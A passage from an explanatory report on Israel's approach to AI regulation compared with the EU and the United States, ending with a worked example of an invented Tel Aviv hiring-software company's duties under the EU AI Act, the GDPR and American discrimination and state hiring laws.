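IAPP describes three layers. The existing regulators are at the bottom and keep their current powers. A government knowledge centre above them advises and coordinates them, and a steering committee at the top advises the centre. Neither the centre nor the committee can make binding decisions or enforce anything.

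Software that ranks job applicants illustrates the practical difference. In the EU, it is a high-risk system, and its provider must meet the AI Act's requirements before selling it. In the United States, the rules depend on the state. In Israel, employers must obey general laws on privacy and equal treatment at work, but no AI statute requires the developer to test the software first.

Regulators have since produced more detailed guidance. In December 2025 a government team on AI in finance recommended that banks and other financial institutions remain responsible for the AI systems they use, including those they buy from others. A guide to privacy-enhancing technologies in AI followed in February 2026. Both are in Morrison Foerster's list of Israeli AI instruments, which contains policy papers, guidance and recommendations but no statute. In July the Privacy Protection Authority advised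 the public on AI agents, warning that their partial autonomy increases the risks to privacy, security and human control.

Responsibility for AI policy has also moved to the prime minister's office. In September 2025 the government decided to set up a National AI Directorate there, with a budget of 120 million shekels for 2026, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Implementing AI in the Israeli Public Service from a Comparative Perspective*. This reversed a 2021 decision that gave the innovation minister the lead on AI regulation, CTech reported. The directorate is supposed to help ministries with regulation, but its main tasks are a national plan and infrastructure such as supercomputers. Israel National News's summary of the programme that the government approved in June 2026 lists infrastructure, research, skills, the labour market, public services and international cooperation,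 but not regulation.

Parliament has dealt with narrower problems. In September 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Law in Israel* (Azaria, Brook and colleagues, 2025) listed two AI proposals and no enacted law. One proposal would have amended the penal code to deal with deepfakes. In 2026 the opposition member Mickey Levy proposed a ban on deceptive political bots (לוי (2026), *הצעת חוק איסור שימוש בבוטים להטעיית הציבור ולהטיית הליכים דמוקרטיים, התשפ"ו–2026*). In June a committee began discussing labels for deepfakes in election campaigns, the news site Kikar HaShabbat reported. The government's own bill that May was about planning permission for AI server farms. After an election, the first bills the new parliament advanced in November were mainly about reversing the previous government's judicial reforms.

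### Personal data in training sets

Israel, the EU and the United States have quite different rules on whether a company may copy public social media posts to train a chatbot.

In the EU the company needs a legal basis under the GDPR, even though the posts are public. Developers usually rely on legitimate interests because asking millions of people for consent is impractical. The OECD report describes this basis as the one considered most suitable for generative AI. The company must show that it has a legitimate aim, that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. The EU's data protection regulators accepted in December 2024 that a developer could pass this test, depending on the facts. The AI Act also requires a public summary of training content, but it does not replace the GDPR.

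American law is more permissive at the start. California's privacy law largely exempts information that people have made public. Another California law makes developers of generative AI publish a description of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. The FTC can intervene later if a company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and the consequences may be serious. In a case about Amazon's Ring cameras, the company had to delete old customer videos and anything it had developed from them.

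Israel's regulator has taken the strictest position on paper. The Privacy Protection Authority's draft guideline of April 2025 applies the 1981 privacy law to AI. According to the law firm Gornitzky, it requires a person's informed consent before anyone uses their data in an AI system. Posting something online does not by itself count as consent to AI training. The authority intended to base enforcement under Amendment 13 on the guideline, according to EBN's *Draft Guidance from the Israeli Privacy Protection Authority* (2025). Morrison Foerster's list does not include a final version of the guideline.

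So an old law with fewer rights than the GDPR could be stricter for AI developers. Consent is unlikely to work here. *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, an OECD blog post that thanks Shmerling Magazanik for her contribution, notes that it can be impossible to tell people in advance how AI may use their data. If so, their consent is hardly informed. A company would have to give up most web data to follow the draft literally, or else rely on the authority not to enforce it.

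The draft Amendment 15 would largely remove this difference by making legitimate interests a legal basis in Israel. But its right to erasure would introduce a problem that Europe has not solved. A company can delete a post from its database, but removing what a trained model has learned from that post may be impractical. The OECD's drafters ask whether the whole model would then have to be deleted, but do not answer.

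### Should Israel pass an AI law?

The government's case for waiting is mainly about exports. High-tech accounts for about half of what Israel sells abroad, and most of the industry's customers are in countries that write their own rules. If Israel passed a statute early and other countries then chose different rules, its companies would have to follow both, and the statute would be hard to change. The Israel Innovation Authority (2025) therefore made compatibility with international regulation and standards an aim of the national programme.

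Europe's trouble with its own timetable supports this argument, since a country that had copied the AI Act in 2024 might now be rewriting its copy. The Act also gives other countries less reason to copy it than the GDPR does. Israel amended its privacy rules partly because the EU lets data flow freely to countries that protect it adequately. The AI Act has no equivalent of an adequacy decision, so copying it would not exempt an Israeli company from any European requirement.

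However, "international rules" is a vague target now that the United States and the EU disagree. The export argument also has little bearing on people in Israel. IAPP's analysis predicted that contracts with foreign customers would do more than government policy to make Israeli companies behave responsibly. A German employer can demand a bias test of the software it buys, but this doesn't necessarily help an applicant in Haifa rejected by a product sold only in Israel.

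IAPP also doubted that sectoral regulation would work, because most regulators lacked the expertise to write AI guidance for their field, the knowledge centre might be underfunded in wartime, and regulators without explicit legal powers might avoid enforcement altogether. It named the Privacy Protection Authority as a possible exception. The finance report suggests that IAPP was too pessimistic about expertise, but the report consists of recommendations, so it does not resolve the doubt about enforcement.

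The Israel Democracy Institute (2025) has criticised how the authority is filling the gap. In an August 2025 letter about the draft guideline, it asked for sharper definitions that distinguish between types of AI uses, products and technologies, and for corrections in light of the wording of the privacy law. The institute did not demand a general AI statute, but its criticism does show a weakness of the government's approach. A regulator with no AI law to apply must stretch an older one, and companies cannot be sure that a court would accept the regulator's reading.

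The institute has also drawn attention to the state's own use of AI. In 2025 a senior finance ministry official, Yali Rothenberg, forecast that AI would replace about 20,000 government employees, roughly a third of ministry staff. The institute counts this forecast as one of two events that marked a turning point in the public debate, which it says then peaked with the decision to create the directorate. Israeli officials must already give reasons for many decisions, but no statute requires a ministry to test an AI system before using it to decide who gets a benefit. This seems the strongest reason for at least a narrow law, which would cost exporters nothing.

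Shmerling Magazanik has not said in print whether Israel should have an AI law, but her statements on privacy bear indirectly on the dispute. In 2019 she advised companies to adopt strict codes while legislators deliberate, which fits the government's preference for soft rules. She and Schwartz called for a comprehensive American privacy law in 2023, after companies had misused health data. That position is closer to the critics' doubts about voluntary restraint.

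## What an Israeli company must do to sell AI in Europe and the United States

Shmerling Magazanik's public work on this question consists mostly of moderating discussions. In June 2019 she moderated parts of a Tel Aviv workshop on the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which was about to take effect. According to the Israel Tech Policy Institute's *Cyber Week 2019* (2019), the workshop focused on Israeli companies because they often have to follow European and American law as well as their own. On her panel, the privacy chiefs of Chanel, Salesforce and Adobe discussed how to manage risk across hundreds or thousands of vendors. An undated Meetup listing also names her as moderator of a panel on privacy compliance at fast-growing technology companies, with speakers from Fiverr, BigID and Healthy.io.

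Two other events reveal even less about her views. IAPP's speaker listing has no recording or summary of her December 2022 talk on American privacy law. The Israel Tech Policy Institute lists a video of a July 2021 conference session on global data protection compliance. Goodwin's *Cyber Week 2021* (2021) announced that one of the law firm's partners would speak there. Her name appears in neither the video list nor the announcement, so she may not have taken part in the session.

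This example applies the law to an invented company, and none of the analysis is Shmerling Magazanik's. The company is based in Tel Aviv and has 90 employees and a turnover of €20 million. It sells software that reads job applicants' CVs, scores each applicant and shows recruiters the highest scores first. Its customers are employers in Germany, Illinois, California and New York City.

### The company's duties under the EU AI Act

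The AI Act covers the company even though it has no office in the EU. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies to anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also applies to foreign providers and deployers when their systems' output is used in the EU. The Act would therefore still cover the company if it kept its servers in Tel Aviv and sent only the ranked list to Munich.

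The company is the provider, because it develops the software and sells it under its own name. The German employer is the deployer. If the company used the software to hire salespeople for a new Berlin office, it would be a deployer too.

If a German recruitment firm sold the software under its own brand, the firm would become the provider, and the Israeli company would have to give it technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which amended the Act, lists these items and adds a fine for failing to supply them.

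If the company depends on a supplier, such as an American developer whose language model runs its software, it needs a written agreement that gives it the information and technical access necessary to comply. A company of this size may struggle to negotiate one with a large developer.

The Act lists ranking applicants as a high-risk use. The exception for minor tasks does not apply, because a score that predicts how well someone will do a job is profiling. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes the European Commission's new draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems, but these are unlikely to change the result because the Act lists this use so plainly.

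Under the high-risk rules, the company must write technical documentation that explains how the software works, what data went into it and how well it performs. It needs a process for managing risks, including foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter rejecting everyone below a certain score without reading their CVs. The software must keep logs, and recruiters must be able to understand a ranking and override it. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing and handling problems.

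The training and test data must suit the place where customers use the software. For instance, a model trained on American CVs might undervalue a German apprenticeship. The company must also look for bias that could lead to discrimination. Comparing the scores of men and women is fairly easy, but comparing those of ethnic groups is harder, because the GDPR gives data on ethnicity special protection and German employers seldom record it. The amended Act lets a provider use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider may not share the data with anyone else and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

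The company can assess its hiring software's compliance itself, without an outside certifier. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the software in an EU database. It must then monitor the software's performance and report serious incidents. These include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking could count even without physical harm.

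The company must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU by written mandate. The representative must cooperate with regulators, keep the documents available to them for ten years, and end the mandate if it has reason to think the company is breaking the Act. A German reseller does not automatically take on this role, but it may be an importer, which has its own duty to check the company's paperwork.

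The Omnibus provides for a simplified documentation form for small and medium-sized companies and lets many of them simplify parts of the quality management system. This company qualifies, but might not if a large group bought it, because the EU would count the group's staff and turnover too.

### Which duties already apply

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which entered into force only six days earlier according to the National Law Review, postponed them by 16 months. For this company, the dates in the official text are:

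| Date | Duty |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Avoid banned practices and support staff in learning about AI |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Make clear to applicants when they are dealing with a chatbot, and mark AI-generated content from new products |
| Since 2 December 2026 | Mark AI-generated content from products on sale before August 2026 |
| From 2 December 2027 | Meet the high-risk duties, including appointing a representative |
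| By 2 August 2030 | Meet the high-risk duties for older products meant for public authorities, even if the design has not changed |

The Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition at work as covering recruitment, so the company cannot offer a feature that infers applicants' emotions from a video interview. The Omnibus weakened the duty to support staff learning by specifying that no employer has to guarantee a particular level of knowledge.

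The marking duty applies only if the software generates content, such as messages to applicants. The marks must be machine-readable, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

Before the Omnibus became law, the Israeli law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande advised companies to use the delay to list their AI systems and compare their practices with the Act. But in *Proposed Changes to the EU AI Act*, the firm also told them that the high-risk duties would not apply to systems already in use by December 2027. This exemption lasts only until a system's design changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline can keep selling the same version to private employers without meeting those duties.

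Relying on this exemption seems a poor plan for AI software because companies regularly retrain it. Normally, an update does not trigger a new assessment if the provider planned for it in the original one. A product from before the deadline had no such assessment, so the company could not be sure which updates it could make without losing the exemption. German employers may also insist on a compliant product, whatever its age.

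Leaving everything until late 2027 would be risky too. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its guidance and template for monitoring products after sale, only three months before the company may need them.

### The maximum fine

A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is the lower of the two. This company has a turnover of €20 million, so it could be fined at most €600,000 for such a breach. Without the rule for smaller companies, the limit would be €15 million, or nine months' turnover.

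The Omnibus extended the lower limit on fines to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the medium-sized category, so the company would not face the €15 million limit as soon as it grew. But regulators can also order software off the market, which might cost the company more than the fine if many of its customers were German.

The GDPR has no equivalent rule for small companies, so its €20 million limit on fines applies to them too. In theory, the company could be fined a full year's turnover, but regulators must keep fines proportionate, which makes this very unlikely. Still, the company should not treat privacy as the smaller legal risk just because the AI Act is newer.

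### Why adequacy does not exempt it from the GDPR

The EU's adequacy decision for Israel lets German employers send personal data there without a special transfer contract, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. Companies that comply with the AI Act must still follow the GDPR, which the Act leaves unaffected apart from narrow exceptions such as the one for bias testing.

An employer that uses the ranking needs its own legal basis and a contract limiting what the Israeli company may do with the data, as the German hospital does for its patient records. If the company keeps the CVs to improve its model, it is acting for its own purposes and needs its own legal basis.

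Collecting public online profiles instead would not avoid the problem. The European Data Protection Board confirmed this in draft guidelines in July 2026, according to Barnea Lande's *Insights & News*.

The GDPR can also apply to the company directly, for example if it offers applicants in Germany their own accounts or tracks their behaviour online. It would then usually need a GDPR representative in the EU as well as its AI Act representative, although the same firm could do both jobs.

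The GDPR restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, that producing a score can be such a decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. An employer who always interviews the ten highest-scoring applicants and ignores the rest might fall under the same rule, even if a recruiter formally approves the list. The company should therefore design the software to give recruiters a reason to look at the other applicants.

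### American law on automated hiring

In the United States, the most important rules for this company are about discrimination. Federal law prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), by disability, or against people aged 40 or over. An employer can break these laws without intending to, if a test puts one group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify using it.

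In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintentional discrimination. This reduces the risk of a federal investigation, but rejected applicants can still sue.

Rejected job applicants may be able to sue the software company as well as the employer. Derek Mobley, who said that employers using Workday's software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sued Workday for discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed his case to continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. These rulings did not find that Workday had discriminated, but they mean that a software company cannot safely assume that only its customers are liable.

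The FTC can act if the company makes misleading claims. In December 2024 the agency accused IntelliVision of advertising its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias without enough evidence. The Israeli company would face the same problem if it promised "bias-free hiring" without tests to support the claim.

New York City has the most specific rule. Since July 2023, employers there may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Employers are responsible for complying, but the Israeli company selling the tool can commission an audit for its customers.

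For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the overall median, then divides it by the highest group's share. If 60% of men and 45% of women scored above the median, the ratio for women would be 45/60, or 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, although a ratio below 0.8 is a traditional warning sign in American discrimination law.

The city's rule covers only tools whose output replaces or largely outweighs human judgement, so many employers can argue that theirs is exempt. In December 2025 the New York State comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

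The Illinois law on AI in employment took effect in January 2026 and applies whether or not the employer intended to discriminate. It also bans using postcodes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic, so the company would have to make sure its scores did not depend on applicants' addresses in this way. Unlike New York City, Illinois does not require an annual audit.

California's civil rights rules have expressly covered automated hiring since October 2025. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years. A court hearing a discrimination claim can consider whether anyone tested the software for bias, so a good test may help the defence.

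The American law firm Fox Rothschild pointed out in *Heroes of Data Privacy Conference* that California's privacy law can also apply to foreign companies, as the GDPR does. From January 2027, rules under this law will require larger employers to notify applicants before letting software replace human judgement in hiring. Even if the Israeli company is too small for the law to cover directly, its customers will need its help to comply.

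Even if Congress overrode these state and city rules, the federal discrimination statutes would remain.

### What the company can do once and what it must do twice

Much of the engineering work serves both markets. The company can keep one record of its training data, one description of how the scores work and one system for logging them. A screen that lets recruiters see the reasons for a score and override it would support human oversight in Germany and might reduce the legal risk in America. The company can also use the same code in both markets to calculate the differences between groups' scores.

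The company needs separate bias tests for Europe and the United States, because good results for applicants in Chicago do not show that the software treats applicants in Hamburg fairly. American employers often ask applicants to state their race voluntarily, which makes New York's audit possible. German employers rarely have such data, and if the company obtains some under the AI Act's exception, it cannot pass the data to an outside auditor. Its European test will therefore have to rely more on sex, age and test CVs.

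The software must also let each customer choose how long to keep applicants' data. German employers usually delete unsuccessful applications after about six months, while California requires employers to keep them for four years, so a single worldwide setting would break one rule or the other.

The legal paperwork for Europe and the United States has little in common. The CE mark, the EU database entry and the authorised representative have no American equivalent, and a European declaration of conformity would not satisfy New York's requirement for an independent audit. Israel also has its own requirements. GDPR Report's *GDPR Israeli privacy law key differences* (2018) warned that a company could comply with the GDPR and still fail to meet Israeli privacy law, because some Israeli obligations were stricter.

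Documents written for European regulators may also become evidence in America, where a rejected applicant's lawyers can demand internal records. A file showing that older applicants scored lower, and that the company knew and did nothing, would help the applicant's case. The company should correct any problem it finds and record how. It would make sense to start with the American bias tests, since American customers already face legal duties, and to design the records so that they can later go into the European documentation.
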